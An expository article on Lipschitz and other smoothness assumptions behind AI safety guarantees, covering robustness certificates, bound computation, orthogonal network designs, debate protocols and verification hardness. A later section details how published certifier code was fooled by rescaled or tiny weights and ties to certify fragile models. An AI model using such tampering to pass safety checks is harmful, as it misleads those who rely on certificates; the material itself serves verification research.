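# Smoothness assumptions in AI safety guarantees, and whether neural networks satisfy them

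## What a smoothness assumption is and why guarantees use one

A smoothness assumption is a premise that a small change in one quantity causes only a small change in another, usually with a numerical limit on how much the second can change. Many mathematical safety guarantees for artificial intelligence depend on such a premise. A proof that an image classifier will keep its answer when somebody slightly alters the picture needs a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change. A proof that a robot can try out new settings without damaging itself needs a limit on how fast safety can fall as the settings change. Some proposals for having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge need a limit on how far small errors about single points can shift the verdict. The most common version is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau,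 Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks with built-in limits of this kind, reports that he published a form of it in 1864 in a study of Fourier series.

### Why tests cannot settle an untested input

Suppose engineers test a system on a million inputs and it behaves well on every one. For any gap between those inputs, there could be a second system that behaves identically everywhere else but does something terrible inside the gap. Both systems would produce the same test results, so no analysis of those results can determine which one the engineers have.

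*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned this argument into a theorem about robots. A simulator predicts the robot's next state, but the real robot deviates from the prediction by an error that engineers have measured at only finitely many points. They want to check a fixed sequence of commands before running it. The checking procedure must either decline or return a "tube", a region that contains every path the real robot might take.

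1. Take any smooth error function r that fits the measurements. Suppose the planned path passes through a point z, and that a small ball around z contains no measurement and no other point of the path.
2. Take a smooth bump φ that equals 1 at z and 0 everywhere outside the ball. For any height a, the functions r + aφ and r − aφ both fit the measurements exactly as well as r does.
3. The two candidate robots follow the same path as far as z. One step later their states differ by 2a.
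4. A tube that holds for both robots must be at least 2a wide in that direction. Since a can be any positive number, no finite width is enough.

So the procedure has to return nothing, return a useless infinite tube, or drop the guarantee that it holds for every function that fits the data. A limit on slope solves this problem. If both candidates have slope at most L, the height a cannot exceed L times the radius of the ball, so a small gap allows only a small bump.

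More data does not help if none of it comes from the region where the guarantee is needed. In a simulated vehicle, Huang and colleagues tested a standard calibration method that fits one error limit to all the measurements and applies it everywhere. On plans that left the measured region, its tubes contained the true path 42.2% of the time with 25 measurements and 4.5% of the time with 400. The extra measurements all came from the same corridor, so they narrowed the tubes without adding information about the region outside it.

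Random testing does give a statistical guarantee. If 1,000 randomly chosen inputs all pass, a statistician can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But the bump could still lie within that 0.3%. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), finitely many random samples can bound how often violations occur, but ruling them out altogether requires something more, such as a known Lipschitz constant. This difference matters most when someone is looking for a failure. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong) take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless the change is large.

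High accuracy doesn't establish smoothness either, because accuracy is an average and smoothness must hold for every pair of inputs. *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (2026) points out that a predictor can match a smooth function almost everywhere and still be arbitrarily steep on a small set. The untested region is even larger for language models, because there are far too many possible texts and internal states for finite safety data to cover. *BarrierSteer* (2026), a method that steers a model's internal states toward a region it has learned to treat as safe, explicitly disclaims any worst-case guarantee.

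### Continuity, Lipschitz and Hölder conditions

Write f(x) for the output at input x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two inputs. The weakest of the usual conditions is continuity. A function is continuous at x if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that d(x, x′) < δ implies |f(x) − f(x′)| < ε.

In words, the output stays as close as one likes provided the input stays close enough. The definition leaves open how close "close enough" is. A Lipschitz bound fills that in with a number L:

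|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′.

The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable function on a region without holes or dents it equals the steepest slope anywhere in the region. A local Lipschitz bound makes the same promise only within a stated region R:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L_R · d(x, x′) for all x and x′ in R.

The function x² has no Lipschitz bound over all numbers, because it keeps getting steeper, but between −1 and 1 the bound 2 holds. Hölder continuity is a looser condition, with a constant C and an exponent α between 0 and 1:

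|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C · d(x, x′)^α.

When α = 1, this is the Lipschitz condition again. A smaller α allows functions such as √x, which is infinitely steep at zero but can change only by a limited amount over a given distance.

What a number buys is easiest to see in an example. Let f(x) be a safety score for a machine running at setting x, and let engineers count a setting as safe if its score is at least 0.5. They test one setting, x₀, and measure 0.9. If L = 2 is a valid bound, then any other setting satisfies

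f(x) ≥ 0.9 − 2 · d(x, x₀),

and the right-hand side stays at or above 0.5 as long as d(x, x₀) ≤ 0.2. One test has certified every setting within distance 0.2, including infinitely many that nobody will ever try. If the measurement could be off by 0.1, the true score might be only 0.8 and the safe distance shrinks to 0.15. Under a Hölder condition with C = 2 and α = ½ it shrinks to 0.04.

Several tests can be combined by taking, at each untested point, the highest lower limit that any tested point supplies. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (Grover, Křetínský and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule to cover a continuous range of states with finitely many stored values. In the example, if the setting runs from 0 to 1, scores of 0.9 at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 certify the whole range. The number of tests needed rises steeply with the number of settings. With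 ten settings, and distance measured by the largest change in any one of them, the same grid needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 tests.

None of this works without a specific number. Continuity alone is not enough, since the bump φ in the robot proof was continuous and even infinitely differentiable. The function sin(1/x) is also continuous for every x above zero, yet it swings between −1 and 1 faster and faster as x approaches zero. Knowing that some Lipschitz bound exists doesn't help either without its value. Grover and colleagues show this with a system whose chance of success follows a regular wave. Every such wave has a Lipschitz constant, but for any finite set of samples one can choose a wave that peaks at each of them, so that all the samples show certain success and the states in between remain completely unknown. Methods that assume an unknown constant can still converge on the right answer eventually,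 but they cannot indicate how far off they are at any given moment.

Some guarantees use a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm instead of a Lipschitz bound. The user first picks a kernel, a function that expresses how strongly the values at two inputs should be related. The norm is a single number that measures how large and how wiggly the unknown function is relative to that kernel. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, reviews the classic result that the RKHS norm is itself a Lipschitz bound if one measures distance with the kernel.

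### Distance, and why a classifier's answer must jump

Every bound in this subject depends on how distance is measured, so *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines a separate constant for each choice of distance on the inputs and the outputs. For example, a computer stores a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. If every number changes by 0.01, the new image is 0.01 away when distance is the largest single change, but about 3.9 away in Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squares of the changes). A guarantee out to 0.2 therefore covers this faint change under the first measure but not the second.

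Text and database records have no obvious geometry, so a common choice is the Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. *Testing Lipschitz Property over Product Distribution* (2012) uses it. This distance can be a poor fit for language, since deleting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A system that reads such sentences correctly has to respond sharply to some changes of size one, so a small Lipschitz bound in this distance would be a defect. The distance has to be chosen so that inputs are close only when the difference between them should not matter.

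A classifier computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. The scores can change smoothly, but the label has to jump, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". If you move gradually from an image with one label to an image with another, the label must switch at some point over an arbitrarily short distance, which no finite L allows. Brau and colleagues conclude that no classifier is strictly Lipschitz unless it always gives the same answer. When researchers call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean its scores. The guarantee for the label then comes from the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest score, since the label cannot switch until that gap has closed.

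### Computed, enforced and assumed bounds

Everything so far assumes a valid L. In practice, L can come from three sources, and some deserve much more trust than others.

A computed bound is calculated from the weights of a trained network. A network is a chain of layers, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound for the whole network. Brau and colleagues observe that every feed-forward network of standard layers has some Lipschitz constant, though they set aside attention layers, which language models use. They also observe that the product is typically far too pessimistic. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which reduces the safe distance in the example above from 0.2 to about 0.0004.

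An enforced bound comes from the network's design. If the builder restricts every layer to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product of those constants is also at most 1, whatever the training data. Computed and enforced bounds can be loose, but they are always true unless the software has errors. However, they only limit how much the network's output changes when its input changes, so a network can provably keep giving the same wrong answer across similar inputs.

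An assumed bound is a premise about a function that nobody can inspect, such as the behaviour of a physical machine, though there can be good reasons for it. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, mention physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulations as sources of a Lipschitz bound, but they know of no way to get an RKHS norm bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), however, describes estimating the Lipschitz constant as similarly nontrivial.

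Data can refute an assumed bound but cannot confirm it. Two measurements that differ by more than L allows prove the bound false, but if no such pair turns up, the function may still be too steep somewhere nobody measured. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving their own method a bound that was too small by a factor of almost 32. The measurements did not contradict the bound, and the method certified a plan that drove the simulated vehicle into an obstacle. After they halved the bound again, the check caught the error in only 9 of 140 conditions. A bigger measurement budget would not fully solve the problem. For functions on strings of d bits, *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) proves that telling Lipschitz functions from functions far from Lipschitz can take a number of samples exponential in d, unless the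 tester makes a very large number of queries instead.

### Unsafe, or only less useful

A bound that is too large is still true, but it rules out some settings the engineers could have used. With L = 4 in place of 2, the machine's safe distance drops to 0.1. If the engineers use L = 2 but the true constant is 8, a setting at distance 0.2 that they believe safe could have a score of zero. *PACSBO* (2024) describes the same asymmetry for the RKHS norm, where overestimating the norm makes the search overly cautious and underestimating it may make the search unsafe.

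The danger of a false bound also depends on how the proof uses it. SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm for tuning machines, tries only settings it has concluded are safe, based partly on an RKHS norm bound. In numerical experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, an invalid bound led to significant safety violations. Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety on a Lipschitz bound and a limit on measurement noise, and uses the statistical model only to choose which safe setting to try next. A badly tuned model then makes the search worse without making it unsafe, although a false Lipschitz bound would still be dangerous.

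Debate can use a smoothness assumption without relying on it for safety. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one AI system splits a claim into subclaims and another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. The protocol requires that small changes in those probabilities have only small effects on the truth of the original claim, but "only for usefulness, not safety". If this assumption fails, the protocol rejects some correct arguments, but an honest estimator can still win against incorrect ones. This property is attractive, but the failure is safe only where rejecting an answer does no harm of its own.

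### Which change the bound covers

The debate example also shows that the smooth function need not be a neural network. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents an earlier protocol with a Lipschitz condition on the verdict as a function of human judgements. For any smoothness assumption, one therefore has to identify the function's input and output.

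A smoothness assumption about a trained network could concern any of at least four variables. The network's output can be written as f(x, D, t, n), where x is the input, D is the training data, t is the number of training steps and n is the model's size. Robustness certificates bound how much the output changes with x while the other three are fixed. Further training produces a different function with a different Lipschitz constant, so a certificate for the old weights does not carry over to the new ones. For this reason, Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, treats a network's response to its input separately from how its sensitivity changes during training.

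Smoothness in D is a property of the training procedure. The natural distance between two datasets is the number of records in which they differ. The closest established notion is differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's record barely alter the probabilities of the possible outputs. Smoothness in t would mean that abilities and behaviour shift gradually from one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to the next, and smoothness in n that a larger model resembles a slightly smaller one. None of these follows from the others. A network whose output changes gradually with its input can still acquire a new ability abruptly between two checkpoints. Similarly, even if a model's average performance improves steadily with size, its output can change very sharply when a particular image is altered slightly.

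## Robustness certificates from a known Lipschitz bound

Engineers can compute or enforce a Lipschitz bound for an image classifier rather than assume one. With either a computed or an enforced bound, they can use the classifier's margin to produce a certificate, which is a proven radius around an input within which the answer cannot change. Once the bound is known, each certificate requires one run of the network and one division.

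### From margin to radius

Let F(x) be the list of scores that the network gives to input x, and let L be a Lipschitz bound for F, with Euclidean distance on both the inputs and the scores. Call the highest-scoring label y and the margin M. Then no change to x with Euclidean length below

M / (L√2)

can alter the answer. The proof takes four steps.

1. Move the input from x to x′, a distance r away. Each score changes by some amount, and the list of these changes has Euclidean length at most L · r.
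2. Pick any rival label j. Suppose y's score falls by a and j's score rises by b. The lead of y over j then shrinks by a + b.
3. Since (a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²), the sum a + b is at most √2 · √(a² + b²). The two changes belong to the list in step 1, so √(a² + b²) is at most L · r, and the lead shrinks by at most √2 · L · r.
4. The lead was at least M to begin with. If r is less than M / (L√2), some of it remains, and this holds for every rival j.

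Suppose a network with L = 1 scores a picture 2.1 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.495. In the worst case, a perturbation of that size lowers "cat" by 0.35 and raises "dog" by 0.35, which produces a tie. With L = 10, the same scores would give a radius of about 0.0495.

A large margin therefore guarantees little robustness unless L is small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but that margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz bound of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

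The factor √2 allows for one score falling as fast as another rises. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, directly bound how fast the difference between each pair of scores can change. They multiply the bound for all layers but the last by the length of the difference between the two labels' last-layer weight vectors. If two labels have similar weights, their scores rise and fall together, and the pairwise bound is much smaller than L√2.

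### Multiplying the layers

A standard layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed list of numbers and applies an activation function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding fixed numbers doesn't change the distance between two inputs, and ReLU never increases it. The matrix multiplies the distance by at most its spectral norm, which is the most it stretches any vector, so the spectral norm is a Lipschitz bound for the whole layer. If the first layer has bound L₁ and the second has L₂, two inputs a distance d apart are at most L₁d apart after the first layer and at most L₂L₁d apart after the second. Repeating this through the last layer shows that the product of the layers' bounds is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

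The product of the layers' spectral norms is a loose bound because it ignores how the layers interact. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But the scalings cancel, so no two inputs move further apart and the true constant is 1. The product would be exact only if each layer's most-stretched output passed through ReLU unchanged and pointed in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

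The slack in the layer product grows with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, describe a 30-layer network with a layer product of about 3.07 × 10¹⁰ but a slope of 0.0015 at the input they examined. The slope at one point is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the constant lies between those two numbers. Some of the slack is avoidable. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier papers used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid activation, when the correct value is ¼. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, this correction makes the product about a million times smaller.

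The exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is hard to compute. The network consists of many linear pieces, and the slope on any one piece is easy to calculate. However, each neuron can be on or off, so even 128 neurons allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, and one would have to find out which of them occur. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm is fast on every network unless P = NP. The problem is also "strongly inapproximable", meaning that, under the same condition, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation on every network.

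Statistical estimates of the Lipschitz constant are faster, but they can be too low, in which case a certificate based on them can overstate the network's robustness. According to Zhou and colleagues, CLEVER, which samples slopes and extrapolates to the steepest one, can seriously underestimate the constant. A certificate needs a provable upper bound on the constant, but not its exact value.

### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

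LipSDP, a method that Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, obtains such a number by keeping track of how the layers interact. Take two inputs and follow the differences between them through the network. For a single ReLU neuron, let v be the difference between the two numbers going in and z the difference between the two coming out. ReLU cannot reverse a difference or enlarge it, so z lies between 0 and v, which means that

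z(z − v) ≤ 0.

LipSDP gives each neuron's inequality a weight λ ≥ 0. Writing Δx for the difference between the inputs and Δy for the difference between the outputs, it then searches for the weights that allow the largest F for which

‖Δx‖² − F‖Δy‖² + Σ λ z(z − v) ≥ 0

holds for all possible values of the differences. For any real pair of inputs the sum at the end is zero or negative, so the rest of the expression cannot be negative. It follows that ‖Δy‖ ≤ √(1/F) · ‖Δx‖, and √(1/F) is a valid Lipschitz bound. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem for which standard solvers exist.

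In the two-layer example above, weights of ½ and 8 give F = 1 and recover the true constant of 1. A variant of LipSDP that needs less computation uses a single weight for each layer. In the same example it gives about 2.1, which is looser than the full method's bound but about half the layer product.

LipSDP requires a lot of computation because one matrix has to represent every neuron at once. Xu and Sivaranjani split the problem into a series of small ones, one per layer, with a matrix that carries the necessary information from each layer to the next. The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to depth. They tested networks of up to 70 layers with up to 120 neurons each, on which ordinary LipSDP exceeded their one-hour limit.

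The method also produces local bounds. If the network's input stays within a small ball, each neuron's input stays within a limited range, where the activation may be much flatter than elsewhere. The tanh activation has a slope of up to 1 in general, but at most about 0.07 for inputs between 2 and 3. A ReLU neuron that stays off throughout the ball has a slope of zero. The algorithm computes these ranges layer by layer and uses the maximum slopes within them instead of the general ones. In the 30-layer network, the resulting bounds came close to the slope at the centre once the ball was small enough. This is nearly the best possible, since no valid bound can be lower than that slope.

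The gain for certificates was smaller but still useful. On a network with three hidden layers that classifies handwritten digits, local bounds gave an average certified radius 6.14 times as large as the product of per-layer bounds did. A local bound holds only within a ball around the input, so the certified radius cannot exceed the radius of that ball. The networks tested are also tiny by current standards. If a network is actually steep, even a better estimate will give a large Lipschitz bound.

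### Building in a bound of 1

The alternative is to make sure that the network never becomes steep. The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which is a matrix W with WᵀW = I. It preserves the length of every input, because

‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖².

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without stretching it in any direction. The Lipschitz constants of a chain of such layers therefore multiply to exactly 1, and the mismatch between layers that made the earlier product loose cannot arise.

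Fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 does not by itself restrict a classifier. Dividing all of a network's scores by its constant L produces a network with a constant of 1 that gives the same answers. Its margins shrink by the same factor, so its certificates do not change either. The constraint matters during training, because it prevents the network from widening its margins simply by making its scores steeper.

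Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to impose the constraint. The oldest is a penalty. Parseval Networks, a design from 2017, add a term to the training loss for every layer:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the root of the summed squares of the entries and β sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero when W is orthogonal. Driving it all the way to zero after every update would be too expensive, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. Small errors then multiply. If each of 32 layers finishes with a norm of 1.05, the product is about 4.8, and a certificate that assumes 1 is almost five times longer than the product can justify. A penalized network therefore still needs a computed bound.

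Parameterization removes that error. Training adjusts an unrestricted square matrix θ, and a fixed formula converts θ into the layer's weights. One formula computes A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A, and then takes the matrix exponential W = exp(A). W is always orthogonal because WᵀW = exp(−A) exp(A) = I. With two coordinates, A contains one free number, which is the angle by which W rotates its input. Every θ gives a valid layer, so ordinary gradient descent works. However, the formula has to run for every layer at every training step. It is also harder to apply to convolutions, the layers that slide one small filter across an image, so several designs use Fourier transforms for them.

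A third approach changes the training step rather than the network. The weights start out orthogonal, but an ordinary gradient step would generally not keep them so. The optimizer therefore removes the component of the gradient perpendicular to the set of orthogonal matrices, then moves along the set by multiplying W by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. This exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W, so in exact arithmetic the bound of 1 holds at every step.

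Some of these constrained networks are too weak to be useful. Plain chains of ReLU layers with limited norms, for example, cannot represent the absolute value function at its full slope, because ReLU outputs zero for every negative input. Replacing ReLU with an activation that sorts small groups of numbers fixes this, as does adding each layer's input back to its output. Brau and colleagues report proofs that networks of both types can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but they know of no such proof for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many labels. Standard attention layers have no global Lipschitz bound and do not fit into these designs.

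### Why training must also widen the margins

A Lipschitz bound of 1 makes certificates valid but does not guarantee that the certified radii are large. A network that gives every label almost the same score can meet the bound and still have certified radii close to zero. To certify a radius ε, a network with L = 1 needs a margin of more than ε√2, which is about 0.2 for a radius of 36/255, a standard benchmark value, and about 1.41 for a radius of 1.

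The training loss therefore has to reward wide margins explicitly. A simple version is the hinge loss

max(0, ε√2 · L − M),

where M is now the correct label's lead over its best rival, and is negative if the network gets the example wrong. The loss falls to zero once the lead is wide enough for the target radius, so training concentrates on the examples that still fall short. GloRo, a design from 2021, adds an extra "not certified" label instead. Its score is the runner-up's score plus ε√2 · L, so the extra label wins exactly when the margin is too small to certify the radius ε. Ordinary training against the correct labels then also pushes the network towards certifiable answers.

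If a classifier gives different answers for two images a distance D apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D, because any point inside both balls would have to receive both answers. Training for large radii therefore tends to reduce accuracy on difficult examples. AOL, a 2022 design, certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 108/255 but classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly. The smaller version of LipNeXt, a 2026 design, trained without extra data, certified 45.9% at the same radius and classified 81.5% of unaltered images correctly.

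### LipNeXt and what its radii allow

Most networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound have been small, often with fewer than 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to 2 billion parameters. It keeps the weights orthogonal during training and saves time by replacing the matrix exponential with the first few terms of its series whenever the step is small.

The LipNeXt researchers also dropped convolutions. They proved that a filter applied to a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a fraction of its features by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing. Removing the shifts reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 85.0% to 62.2%.

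In the results below, clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. The generated images are extra training data from a diffusion model, a type of AI image generator.

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
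| 256 million parameters, no generated images | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million parameters, generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million parameters, generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At the same network size, generated images added 11.6 percentage points of certified accuracy at the longest radius. Doubling the size then added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but less than one point of certified accuracy at either of the two longer radii. Without generated images, making the network larger still improved clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset.

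ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, is much harder. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, an earlier design with 86 million parameters, had certified 37.6% at that radius, or 40.7% with generated images. LipNeXt did better without generated images but used more than twenty times as many parameters. A separate LipNeXt model, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius. The best earlier certified accuracy in the LipNeXt paper's comparison was 14.2%. Radius 1 is a common test for randomized smoothing, which obtains probabilistic certificates by adding noise to the input.

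These radii are visually small. Digital images store each colour value as a level from 0 to 255, and the benchmarks divide by 255 to scale the values to between 0 and 1. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image to change by about 0.65 of a level each (36/√3,072). Brightening the whole image by one level moves it a distance of about 55/255, which is outside that radius. A radius of 108/255 allows every value to change by almost two levels. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 255 levels each, a distance of about 1.73, which is outside even the radius of 1.

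The same radius also allows a smaller average change to each pixel value in a larger image. In a 224 by 224 image, a radius of 1 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.66 of a level, and a radius of 36/255 changes it by less than a tenth of a level. LipNeXt's ImageNet certificates rule out every attack inside the ball, including those not yet invented, but small stickers, rotations and lighting changes usually fall outside it.

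### A stable answer can be wrong

The proof does not use the correct label, so a wrong prediction can have a large certified radius, for example when a network classifies a lorry as a ship with high confidence.

Researchers report certified robust accuracy because it counts only answers that are both certified and correct. Measuring it requires labelled test data, though, and a user with a new picture has no label to check. Tobler and colleagues trained a simple CIFAR-10 network and could certify 46.12% of its answers at a radius of 0.141, roughly 36/255. Only 35.95% of the test images were both certified and correct, so more than a fifth of the certified answers were wrong. On handwritten digits, where accuracy was far higher, the figures were 95.74% and 95.40% at a radius of 0.3.

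### When the certifier is wrong

The theorem assumes a valid L, but the program that calculates L can contain mistakes. Tobler and colleagues found three exploitable flaws in the published code for GloRo. Two were programming errors, and the third came from rounding.

The most striking error was in the code for spectral norms. GloRo used the power method, which starts with a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by MᵀM (where M is the layer's matrix) and measures how far M stretches the result. After each multiplication, the code divided the vector by its length to rescale it to length 1, first adding 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. For a layer with very small weights, the added number can be larger than the length. The rescaled vector is then too short, which makes the estimated norm too small.

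To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes cancel out, so the network's true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the calculated constant became tiny. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test digits were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified digits.

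Rounding caused a similar failure. In a network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest numbers that the computer's standard format can represent properly, the calculated Lipschitz constant was exactly zero, so every answer received a certificate of unlimited radius. The remaining error was that the code certified the answer at any radius when all the scores were equal, even though a tie means the input lies on the boundary between labels. An attacker who knows the weights can search for inputs that produce ties.

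These cases required someone to tamper with the model or the input. On a normally trained MNIST network, the GloRo code certified 95.76% of test digits and a corrected certifier certified 95.74%. The risk is greatest when the model comes from a stranger, who could publish a fragile network that passes the standard check.

Even without programming errors, the power method is not safe, because it approaches the norm from below and gives too small an estimate if it stops early. For example, a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged has a norm of 2, but it stretches a vector with equal parts of both coordinates by a factor of only about 1.58, so a power method started from that vector begins with an estimate that is too low. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every stretch factor and lets the largest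 one dominate. After n rounds, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then the 2ⁿ-th root. The result is never below the spectral norm.

| Rounds | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both methods converge quickly, but only Gram iteration gives a valid bound at every stage. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration with exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. When they shorten a number to save time, they add the largest possible error back into the bound. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about code, and proved that it never certifies an answer that could change within the stated radius. Zhou and colleagues instead store every number as an interval and round its ends outwards, so that the true value stays inside.

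On CIFAR-10, the proven certifier's certified robust accuracy was only 0.22 percentage points below that of the unproven code. Calculating the bounds for a network with only 1,536 hidden neurons took 19 hours on a laptop, although each certificate after that took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only simple ReLU networks without convolutions. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds at every step.

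LipNeXt raises the same problem on a much larger scale. It trains with 16-bit numbers and shortened series, both of which make its matrices slightly non-orthogonal. Hu and colleagues correct the matrices after each pass through the training data, but the corrected matrices are also rounded. If each of 32 blocks stretched distances by 0.1% too much, the true bound could be as high as 1.03, and certificates based on a bound of 1 could be about 3% too long. An upper bound calculated from the finished weights, as in Gram iteration, would show how large the error is, and dividing by that bound instead of 1 would correct for it.

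## Verifying networks and the systems they control

Engineers who have a network's weights can do more than calculate a Lipschitz bound. They can prove what the network does over a whole region of inputs without assuming that it is smooth. They need a smoothness assumption again when the network controls a physical machine, because the machine has no weights to inspect.

### Bounding the output over a region

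A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with at most one piece for each on/off pattern of its neurons, so a solver could find the highest output over a region by checking every piece. As with the exact Lipschitz constant, there are usually far too many pieces to check. Practical verifiers therefore use bound propagation to quickly overestimate the output, then use branch-and-bound to divide the problem into cases only where that estimate is too loose.

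A network with two neurons is enough to show both. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The task is to prove that y always stays below 2.5.

1. Start with intervals. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds, with distance measured by the largest single change, also gives 4.
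2. Intervals ignore the fact that the two neurons share their inputs. For any z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Substituting this line for both neurons gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels. The bound falls to 3.
3. Now split on the first neuron. If it is off, y equals h₂, which is at most 2, and this case needs no more work. If it is on, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, but the line for h₂ still allows y to reach 3.
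4. Within the remaining case, split on the second neuron. If it is on, y = 2x₁. If it is off, y = x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2.

Every case gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property. Relaxed verification stops after step 2, so it leaves some true properties unproved. Given enough time, exact verification keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Neither can approve an unsafe network unless the software makes an error.

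α,β-CROWN, the strongest current verifier, refines both parts. It also needs lines below each neuron's output, and ReLU(z) is at least αz for every α between 0 and 1, so the tool searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bound. After a split, it feeds the new information ("this neuron is on") back into the bounds, and it processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

### Why the worst case is hard

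Guy Katz and colleagues, who published the exact solver Reluplex in 2017, proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given the right on/off pattern of the ReLUs, a linear program can quickly find an input that violates the property. It is as hard as any problem in NP because networks can encode 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds.

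To see how, write true as 1 and false as 0. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the neuron

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Inputs such as 0.5 would be meaningless, so each variable x gets two more neurons that compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This difference is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Some input makes all these quantities zero exactly when the 3-SAT formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, which is possible only if P = NP.

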